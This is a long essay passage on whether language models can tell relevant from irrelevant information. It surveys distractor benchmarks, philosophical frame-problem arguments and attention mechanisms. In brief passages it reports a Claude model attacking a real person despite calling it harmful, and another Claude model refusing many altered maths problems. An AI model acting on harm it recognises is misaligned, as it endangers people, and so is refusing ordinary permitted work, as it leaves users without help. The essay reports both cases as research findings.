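*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GSM-IC, a set of 58,052 arithmetic problems that each contain a distractor, which is added information that should not change the answer. For example, suppose Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica is now 24, and the information about the father is the distractor. The problems were made by adding single irrelevant sentences to 100 school arithmetic problems. The paper tests two models from the GPT-3 family on 4,000 of them.

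Given one worked example, the model Codex solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only six of the 100 original problems. In one problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, and the model must work out the cost of a year's supply, which is $48. When the researchers added that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96, $960 or $192, depending on how they prompted it.

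Codex had some ability to tell relevant information from irrelevant information. It scored 80.7% when the added sentence was on another subject, such as somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on the same subject as the problem. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems.

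*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known example of this weakness. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse on GSM-NoOp, the paper's set of problems with such irrelevant remarks. The accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini fell by over 65%, and that of o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time, also fell considerably. Showing the stronger models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, did not restore their accuracy.

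Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. But they also suggest a more specific cause, that the problems in the training data probably contained only the information needed to solve them. School problems seldom include irrelevant numbers. People rely on a similar convention when they assume that there is no bridge in McCarthy's river puzzle because none is mentioned. Like the network that recognised cows by their pastures, a model that learned to use every number would have learned a rule that worked in training but failed elsewhere. If that is the cause, the kiwi problem shows that these models had a bad habit, but not whether later models could learn a better one.

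Current models have largely learned to ignore irrelevant information. By 2025 the leading models were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models stayed highly accurate on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes a test of eight models on competition mathematics, with the text of each problem altered in 13 mechanical ways. The leading models mostly coped, except that Anthropic's Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Models with downloadable weights did much worse, with average drops in accuracy of up to 54%. When these models had to solve several unrelated problems in a row, they also became less accurate on the later ones, perhaps because the earlier problems still interfered.

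In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant information still interfered with how models chose reasoning steps and did the arithmetic within them. They generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of the solution steps, so that they could control exactly where each piece of irrelevant information attached.

### Text that looks relevant

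Arithmetic is a narrow test because a distractor there is usually a stray number. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 11 datasets that cover reasoning, questions about documents, social bias and the use of software tools. The models received each task in four versions: alone, with an unrelated document, with an unrelated chat history, and with text that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

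The look-alike text usually lowered scores the most. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% on questions that require facts from several documents, 81% when an unrelated document was added, and 33% when look-alike text was added. On competition mathematics, look-alike text lowered its score only from 87.7% to 83.2%. This may be because a mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas answering from documents requires deciding which ones to believe. Lee and colleagues found that models working as agents, which use tools over several steps, did better than the plain models on clean tasks and worse on cluttered ones. They attribute this partly to agents accepting whatever their tools return. Some of these failures may therefore come from relying on untrustworthy text as much as from misjudging what is relevant.

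The paper's most striking figure, a drop of about 80%, comes from a small model whose harmonic mean score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. One very low score can drag down a harmonic mean, and this model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell from about 48 to 27. That 45% drop is still large, but it does not suggest that the model had almost stopped working. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in this test.

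### Does longer reasoning help?

More reasoning might help a model notice that a detail is irrelevant, or it might lead the model to find a use for it. Gema and colleagues tested this with very easy questions whose answer is always two. A typical question states that you have an apple and an orange, adds some probabilities or a piece of computer code, and then asks how many fruits you have.

Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it answered without reasoning. With long reasoning, it scored 85–90% when the distractors were mathematical and about 80% when they were code. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it did better with longer reasoning when the distractors were code. In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer but returned to the distractors because they were trying to use everything in the question. Dennett's robot R2D1 also went through the irrelevant facts one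 by one, but it did so in order to ignore them.

DeepSeek's R1 showed the largest drop in accuracy, on questions with five mathematical distractors. Among five answers to each question, the shortest were right 70% of the time and the longest 30%. This does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model that is already confused may take longer to finish. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1 no longer showed this drop. Claude Opus 4 did get worse as they increased it, which is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself do harm.

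Another of their tasks is closer to the judgements that a hospital or a school has to make. The models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound important but were less useful for predicting grades. Other models gave mixed results. When the researchers included eight or 16 example students with their actual grades, all the models made smaller errors, and Opus 4 continued to rely mainly on study time however long it reasoned.

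Irrelevant details in pictures can also distract models. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) compares models that read images with versions of the same models trained to reason. The reasoning versions generally mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often, especially in their wrong answers. A model that picks up such a cue can base further reasoning steps on it.

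Newer results are more favorable to reasoning. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put nonsense before questions and found that even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much less sensitive to it, although raising effort from medium to high did not further reduce the worst failures. In a November 2026 test of elementary questions, more effort either helped the leading models or made little difference. Neither test included the kind of tempting clue that misled Claude Opus 4, so the old weakness may survive in some form. But it varied from model to model even in 2025, and there is no good reason to treat it as a general law about reasoning.

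### Getting it right every time

The average score on a test can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose adding an irrelevant paragraph raises a model's accuracy on one question from 40% to 60% and lowers it on another from 60% to 40%. The average stays at 50%, so the model appears to have ignored the paragraph, even though its accuracy on each question changed by 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in accuracy on question $i$ after they add the irrelevant text. For $N$ questions, they compare

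$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

They also report the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. The irrelevant text was about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, so it could not contain a clue. Each model answered each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, with its reasoning switched off or at the lowest setting. The table gives some results for a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The last column is adjusted for the drops that chance alone would produce.

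| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change (points) | Drop in the worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the questions that suffered most. As few as ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so nobody could list the vulnerable questions in advance. Ambiguous wording did not predict which answers would change. A model's own uncertainty modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

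Made-up words can also lead to a wrong answer, but for a slightly different reason than in the kiwi problem. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has treated their size as relevant. Since made-up words have no meaning that could be relevant, they seem to disturb the computation instead, much as a noise might make somebody lose count. Better judgement about relevance might not prevent that.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on the newest models. Its test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but have the same logic and difficulty. The paper compares a model's success on a single try with its chance of getting all 16 tries right when it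 answers each question in a family four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some gap is inevitable, because a model has 16 chances to fail. If each try had an independent 97.8% chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on the same few questions. The test is also harder than everyday use, since it includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

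The pattern of failures within each family is more direct evidence of whether models can tell what is relevant. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so it usually had the skill the family required. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together led to only 11 wrong answers. A change that the researchers considered superficial greatly affected models from several companies.

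However, when Kelly and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers, it attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture rather than misjudging relevance. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score for getting every try right from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

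### Ignoring what matters

Models also make the opposite mistake, often because a question looks familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that sound like famous puzzles but have trivial answers. One describes a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but the models often recognised the birthday problem and began the complicated calculation it normally requires. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

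The newest models still occasionally miss details that matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers came from accepting a false premise or solving the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a crucial detail. That is less than 1% of all answers, on questions that researchers had chosen because models found them difficult. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the errors, but this kind of mistake is now rare on short questions.

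In practice, the detail that matters may be missing. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is pregnant should ask before prescribing some drugs, and a good assistant should do the same. *Humanity's First Exam* does not directly test whether models ask for missing details, because each model gets one message and cannot request more information. When the models were wrong, they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of cases. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a hedge is a useful warning.

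A model can also recognise that a fact matters and still not act on it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling Claude Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

### People make some of the same mistakes

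People are an obvious but imperfect standard of comparison for AI models. Shi and colleagues cite studies going back to the 1970s in which irrelevant information made children and some adults worse at solving problems.

Kelly and colleagues gave people the first question in each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine. They answered 90.8% of the final questions correctly, less than the 97.8% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored across the whole test. The human score is slightly inflated, because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved. Before that, it was 80.3%. People also accepted false premises. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. Nobody measured how often one person would get all 16 tries right, so it is unclear how people compare with models on consistency.

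People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily handled the tasks that gave the models the most trouble, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. A model's success on a hard task is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice something obvious.

People's and models' mistakes look more alike on questions about everyday cause and effect. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with a missing word and two possible completions. People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, while many smaller models scored about the same as people or worse.

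In one kind of scene, something is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. No matter what the thing is, it is still north of him. Yet people were right 64% of the time when it was far away, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Gemma 4 12B, a small model that matched the human pattern most closely, also did worse with nearby things. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people rarely think in compass directions.

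In another pair of scenes, the soup's location matters. If the soup is on the stove when Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both people and models got this right. If the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets colder, but both groups often got this wrong. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless it affected the soup. That assumption is usually a good one in ordinary conversation, but it also leads a model to subtract the small kiwis.

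Inattention alone does not explain these human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to repeat the mistake when they saw the question again, and some defended their answers. Experiments that interfered with individual units inside language models found that the units that responded to a scene's particular content, rather than its abstract structure, contributed most to making the models' answers resemble people's.

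People are also swayed by irrelevant details and seem to manage anyway, so the kiwi problem does not show that models lack a kind of reasoning that people always use. The comparison is less reassuring for anyone deciding where to use a model, because models and people can perform similarly on average but make very different mistakes.

### A test of the frame problem

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tried to test the frame problem directly. Each of 13 models acted as a city guide. The prompt listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse, train delays at the station and mimosa in bloom in a park. The model had to decide which facts affected a visitor's route to the library and which it could ignore. Then construction began on the way, the path by the café was closed, and the visitor also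 wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

The second part is well chosen because it makes previously unimportant facts relevant. The train delays seemed irrelevant to the route to the library, but they matter to someone who now needs a train. A model that had fixed its list of relevant facts at the start would have to revise it.

Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models were all small, and none averaged more than 28. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to respond well to the problem.

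The scores support a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. Although Oka hid the models' names, it may still have scored answers written in its own style higher. Only one of the six marks was specifically for selecting relevant information, while others rewarded qualities such as clear explanation. There was also no map, so nobody could check whether the unstable building was near the route, and GPT-4o could judge only whether an answer sounded sensible, not whether the route was good. Some of the small models gave the same answer all five times, so repeating the test on them added no information.

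The larger difficulty is that the prompt made the task much easier than the one Fodor described. He asked how a reasoner finds the few facts that matter among everything it believes, but these models received only ten facts and a hint that some were irrelevant. Even so, they could dismiss the mimosa in a sentence without first proving that flowers do not block roads, which Dennett's robots could not do. All these models are now old. A harder test would leave the important fact out of the prompt or bury it in months of a city's records.

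### Does trained judgement carry over?

A model trained to ignore distractors may have learned to judge relevance, or only to recognise the distractors in its training. Early results were discouraging. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed two small models eight solved problems, each containing an irrelevant remark, and then gave them a different problem with its own irrelevant remark. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

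Training models to ignore irrelevant information has worked better than giving them examples in a prompt. Yang and colleagues found that models trained on problems with strong distractors also improved on problems outside the range of their training. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways and tested it on separate data. With look-alike text in the prompt, the untrained model's average score was 24.6. Training it to imitate good answers lowered the score to 16.7, while rewarding it for correct answers raised it to 31.5. Also rewarding it for picking out the helpful information raised the score to 33.4.

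The gain carried over to tasks the model had not trained on, and most of it came from rewarding correct answers alone, without anyone telling the model which parts of the text were relevant. But the researchers had put distractors in the training problems, and the test problems used the same kinds, so a new kind of distractor would be a harder test.

General training to make a model more useful can also make it more distractible. Zhang and colleagues compared Gemma 4 12B before and after the final stages of its training. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but adding nonsense to the questions caused a larger drop in the worst-affected tenth, 40.7 points compared with 24.5 before.

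Moral judgement also requires a model to recognise what matters in situations its trainers did not foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is quite different from acting, so this is evidence that training can carry over from one to the other. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits, so a high score on familiar cases can be misleading.

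Such successes do not seem to be typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which some kinds of training carried over and others did not. Kutasov and colleagues could tell which did only because they also tested the models on situations unlike those in training.

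## Is there a reason of principle why no machine could make this judgement?

A test measures particular models, and later models may pass a test that current ones fail. Some philosophers and biologists make the stronger claim that computers, or at least computers that work in certain ways, cannot judge what is relevant. No score could settle this claim, because they think a good score shows only how well a machine imitates beings who can. Each of their arguments rests on a premise about what such computers can do, and each implies some kind of failure that we can look for.

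### Know-how and the everyday world

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), objected that AI researchers were trying to explain intelligent behaviour without mentioning that people have bodies. Dreyfus and Dreyfus developed the case in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which Hubert wrote with his brother Stuart. They aimed their argument at symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to stored facts. It runs roughly as follows:

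1. A fact is relevant only in relation to people's purposes and a background of shared practices.
2. That background consists of know-how, which nobody can break down into facts and rules.
3. A symbolic program can work only with facts and rules that make sense without any background.
4. So a symbolic program cannot tell which facts are relevant.

To support the first step, they quote Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the "simple parts of a chair". A carpenter might divide a chair into legs, seat and joints, and a chemist might divide it into cellulose and glue. Each list already reflects a purpose. For the second step, they describe a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years. The child may learn typical responses to typical cases without having a theory of liquids. People who try to write down such a theory find that applying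 it takes more common sense, or that it becomes too complicated to be what the child knows.

If this argument is right, attempts to write common sense by hand should fail, and they did. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could obey typed commands about toy blocks. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that the worlds of business and the theatre make sense only to somebody who already understands everyday life, so everyday life cannot be assembled from them. Winograd lost faith in the approach, and the CYC project later met much the same difficulty on a larger scale.

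The argument does not apply to every computer, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus did not say that it did. They treated neural networks, which need no explicit rules, as a serious alternative. They define know-how as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, which is close to what a network gets from its training examples. Seymour Papert, one of the researchers they criticised, had objected years earlier to the appeal to the body. In an essay reproduced in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he points out that whether a mechanical arm can move fast and precisely enough to catch a ball is a routine technical question, which reflections on human existence cannot settle.

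Hubert Dreyfus also objected that any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so something has to make a network generalise as people do. He thought this would take a human-like body and needs. If so, networks without bodies should pick up strange similarities, and some have, including the one that recognised cows by their pastures. The no-free-lunch theorems also support his claim that some constraint is needed, but they do not show that it must be a body. Language models without bodies now answer most simple questions about everyday life correctly. Their remaining mistakes on such questions mostly come from misreading pictures. This might reflect a lack of physical experience, but they read most pictures correctly too.

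### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a distinction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that critics of AI have borrowed. He imagined that you have broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and have to decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
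| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

This is a small world with two possible states, and you can work out the best action if you know how likely each state is and how much you mind each outcome. Savage obtained it from what he called the grand world, which includes every detail, by ignoring differences between states, such as the weather outside. You can't use the calculation to check whether you ignored the right things. If a guest is allergic to eggs, the table leaves out the fact that matters most. Savage could give no general criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

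Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, turn this into an argument about algorithms. Their term "relevance realization" means turning an open situation into a defined problem. They argue that:

1. Before an agent can solve a problem, it has to pick out the features, goals and actions that define it.
2. In a large world, nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, and relevant features have no property in common that a rule could look for.
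3. An algorithm works only within definitions that somebody has given it.
4. So an algorithm cannot pick out what is relevant for itself.

They add that every organism can do this, even a bacterium, and conclude that living and thinking are not, at bottom, computation.

The second step involves a regress. If a program treated the choice of features as another search problem, it would need a set of candidates to search through, and choosing those would be another problem, and so on. Rules of thumb do not help, because the program would have to identify what kind of situation it was in before it could choose a rule.

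The regress is a strong objection to choosing every frame by deliberate search. However, it must stop somewhere in organisms too, and Jaeger and colleagues describe how. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison without having worked out that either matters, because it inherited the habit from ancestors that survived. If an inherited habit can stop the regress in a bacterium, we need a reason why a trained habit could not stop it in a network. Their reason is that the bacterium pursues its own goal of staying alive, while a program's goals come from outside. That may be so, but judging what matters to a goal does not require having set it. A radiologist can judge which marks on an X-ray matter to a stranger's diagnosis, even though someone else asked the question.

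The claim that an algorithm works only within given definitions is also weaker than it looks. A language model has a fixed list of tokens, but this limits what it can describe about as little as the alphabet limits what people can write. A model can mention the guest's possible allergy even if the omelette problem didn't include allergies. The limit is more serious when the information never reaches the model, as when the eye clinics' records left out the lighting, though a person who saw only those records would have faced the same limit.

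Jaeger and colleagues also draw on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They suggest that a large world likewise cannot be completely formalised. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that no algorithm can completely capture a living cell, because the processes that build its parts are themselves products of other processes in the same cell. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart answered him in 2009 by writing out such a loop in the lambda calculus, a standard notation for computable functions, though they left open whether life involves something more.

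Even if Rosen was right, his argument would show only that an algorithm misses something. Gödel's theorem does not show that people miss less. Jaeger and colleagues hold that algorithms can imitate parts of relevance realisation but can never capture all of it. A partial imitation may still be enough for a particular job, and a pneumonia detector that imitated good judgement better than most doctors would be useful. If every success counts as imitation, no test could count against their claim.

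An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), makes clearer predictions. It lists seven parts of general intelligence. Jaeger thinks algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn, at least in some forms, but cannot use common sense, handle ambiguity, create new representations of what they know, or set their own goals. As predictions about behaviour, the claims about common sense and ambiguity have failed. The best models do better than people on some tests of everyday cause and effect, and language models routinely explain puns, although Jaeger wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings.

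The other two are harder to assess, partly because Jaeger counts any goal that can be traced back to a programmer as the programmer's. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes AI's impressive work in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. New mathematics often needs new concepts, but a critic can reply that mathematics is a small world. Heylighen also cites early evidence that AI agents do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. The small-world argument predicts this kind of failure, but the evidence would be much stronger if the gap stayed the same while models improved at everything else.

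### Must something be at stake?

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is processing representations, which computers do very well. Judgement is careful thought committed to getting the world itself right. For example, a navigation program can reckon the shortest route on its map, but a driver who sees that a bridge on the route is gone stops trusting the map.

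Smith argues that any description of the world may be wrong, so good judgement means treating the world, not the description, as the authority. He thinks a system will do this only if the difference matters to it. In his view, nothing matters to present computers, so they can only reckon. The philosopher John Haugeland had made the same point, saying that computers "don't give a damn". Jaeger and colleagues offer a biological version of the argument, in which things can be good or bad for an organism because it can die.

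The doubtful step is the claim that correcting a description requires caring about it. People who care tend to keep checking, but a frightened parent can care a great deal and still focus on the wrong symptom. A surgeon may judge a patient's case well and never think of the patient again. Training can also reward a program for detecting that its description no longer fits the situation, whether or not anything matters to the program.

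Smith's account predicts systems that carry on confidently after their picture of the world has gone wrong, and systems that can state what matters without acting on it. Researchers have seen both. Even the newest models usually gave a definite answer when they were wrong, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person although it could often say that this would be harmful. The kiwi problem fits the account less well, because it looks more like a bad habit in arithmetic. The first two cases do not show that the systems fail for lack of caring, because smokers also know what matters and have a great deal at stake, yet still smoke.

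If a stake turns out to be necessary, engineers might be able to build a machine that has one. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, write that sensitivity to relevance has proved difficult to engineer, and look for a better design in the way living things maintain themselves. Smith does not rule out that some future artefact could have judgement, so his argument is about the computers we have, and its conclusion is weaker than Jaeger's.

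### Does any theory explain how people do it?

One popular theory of the brain seemed to offer an answer. According to active inference, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report. When a prediction is wrong, it can reduce the error by changing its expectations or by acting so that the world matches them. The theory also includes a measure of how far to trust each signal, called its precision. In a simple case, the brain revises an estimate like this:

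$$\text{new estimate} = \text{expectation} + w \times (\text{observation} - \text{expectation}), \qquad w = \frac{\pi_o}{\pi_o + \pi_e},$$

where $\pi_o$ is the precision of the observation and $\pi_e$ that of the expectation. Suppose a driver expects the car ahead to be 50 metres away, and a glimpse suggests 30. In fog, $w$ might be 0.25, and the new estimate is 45 metres. On a clear day, $w$ might be 0.9, and the new estimate is 32.

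Some supporters propose that relevance is just this weighting, a reply that *Framing the predictive mind* discusses among possible answers to its doubts about the theory. But the driver's brain must already treat fog, and not the colour of the other car, as a reason to trust the glimpse less. The formula gives the influence a signal should have once its precision is known, but it doesn't explain how the brain works out which circumstances affect precision. Supporters can answer that the brain learns this too, and that people choose what to look at by predicting the consequences of their actions. Jaeger and colleagues object that choosing actions this way requires already having goals, which the theory does not explain.

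*What active inference still can't do* (2025), published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, concludes that no version of this account, including the latest, explains how agents find what is relevant. It adds that every other framework in cognitive science has also failed to explain this.

That last point makes the result hard to use against machines in particular. People judge relevance every day although nobody can explain how, so the lack of an explanation cannot show that the ability is missing. The lack of an explanation would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to understand relevance before they could build it in, as McCarthy's approach required. An engineer who wrote an active-inference model by hand would have to choose its variables, and we should expect the model to miss whatever the engineer left out. Nobody wrote a theory of relevance into a language model, so we have to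 test it to find out whether it succeeds. The main problem with having no theory is that nobody can say in advance which cases the model will get wrong.

### How language models avoid the search

Heylighen starts from much the same biology as Jaeger and colleagues, and agrees that AI has no drive to survive and no goals of its own. But he concludes that language models have "side-stepped" the frame problem.

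Heylighen's argument begins with the size of the search. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces $30^{60}$ sequences, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10^{2000}$ forms. No computer could evaluate them all, and animals do not attempt such searches. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen regards values like this aversion to bitterness as filters that direct attention to what matters. A language model has no body to give it such values, but it learns from text whose writers had already selected what was worth mentioning, so it can go straight to a few plausible next steps.

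The part of a language model that does most to select context is called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where a model has to connect "it" with "class". For each token $i$, attention gives every available token $j$ a weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

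Here $q_i$ is a list of numbers representing the information relevant to token $i$ from its context, $k_j$ is a list representing the information available from token $j$, and $d$ is the length of each list. The model then mixes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. For example, suppose that for "it" the scores inside the exponential are 3 for "class", 1 for "student" and 0 for two other words. The weights are then about 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%.

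Standard attention does go through everything in the text. It scores each token against itself and every earlier token, which makes about half a million pairs in a passage of 1,000 tokens, and it does this many times over. But each score takes only a quick multiplication of numbers, whereas Dennett's robot needed a separate chain of reasoning to dismiss each fact. The numbers that produce the scores also contain what the model learned in training, so the model can use this knowledge without first deciding what to look up. Fodor's dilemma between consulting every belief and consulting a fixed few therefore does not arise in its original form.

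The weights may still be wrong. Training adjusts them to reduce error, so a model can learn to attend to a spurious feature as readily as to a relevant one. Heylighen's reply succeeds against the claim that judging relevance must always require an impossible search, but it does not show that a machine will judge well.

Heylighen goes further, arguing that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using people as raw material, because the idea is too alien to the values in its training text. Claude Mythos 5's attacks make it hard to accept that human values will reliably filter out harmful steps. Millière and Buckner give one reason for caution, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a system trained to predict text can do nothing else. Developers train models further for other purposes, and even the original training goal does not fully describe what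 a model has learned to do. This counts against Jaeger's view that a language model only completes phrases, and it weakens Heylighen's assumption that a model's plans will stay close to what human authors would find plausible.

### A real solution or a borrowed one

A critic could accept that language models find relevant facts but say that people did the work. A similar dispute concerns the symbol grounding problem, the question of how words come to be about things in the world and not just about other words. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds, as its full title states, that language models "circumvent" this problem, which suggests that they get the benefit of a solution without having one.

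People also learn most of what they know about relevance from others, so borrowing is not in itself a defect. Few of us discovered for ourselves that mosquitoes, not swamp air, carry malaria. Borrowed judgement is a problem if it fails in cases that the people it came from never described. We would then expect models to do well on familiar subjects and badly on unfamiliar ones.

Millière and Buckner describe evidence on this from grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Researchers trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs stood next to each other. The models still applied the rule correctly to new sentences in which many words separated the two, so they had not just learned to copy the nearest noun. In another experiment, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a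 model and its agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model was using the factor that matters.

But grammar is unusually regular, and according to the same survey, small changes in wording can make a model's performance collapse on other tasks. People are unreliable too, so occasional collapses do not show that machines differ from people in principle. To show that, a critic would need to find situations that people can handle when new to them but that models keep failing, even after receiving the same information and the same chance to explore.

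The chance to explore is important because people learned some of what they know by trying things, and they wrote down only some of the results. Heylighen thinks that no AI system could gather such knowledge alone, and that people working with AI and scientific instruments will do it better. He may be right that this collaboration works best, but the obstacle to an AI system working alone is limited access to the world, which engineers can change. For example, a model that can order a second X-ray without the hook can learn something about hooks that nobody has written down.

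## If a machine could make this judgement, would it still need a human overseer?

Suppose a machine could tell relevant factors from ignorable ones as well as any person, even in places unlike those it had learned from. A hospital that bought it might hope to do without the people who now choose a model's data, approve it for new clinics and check its answers. Whether that would be sensible depends on what those people contribute, which philosophers of science disagree about.

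### What people supply now

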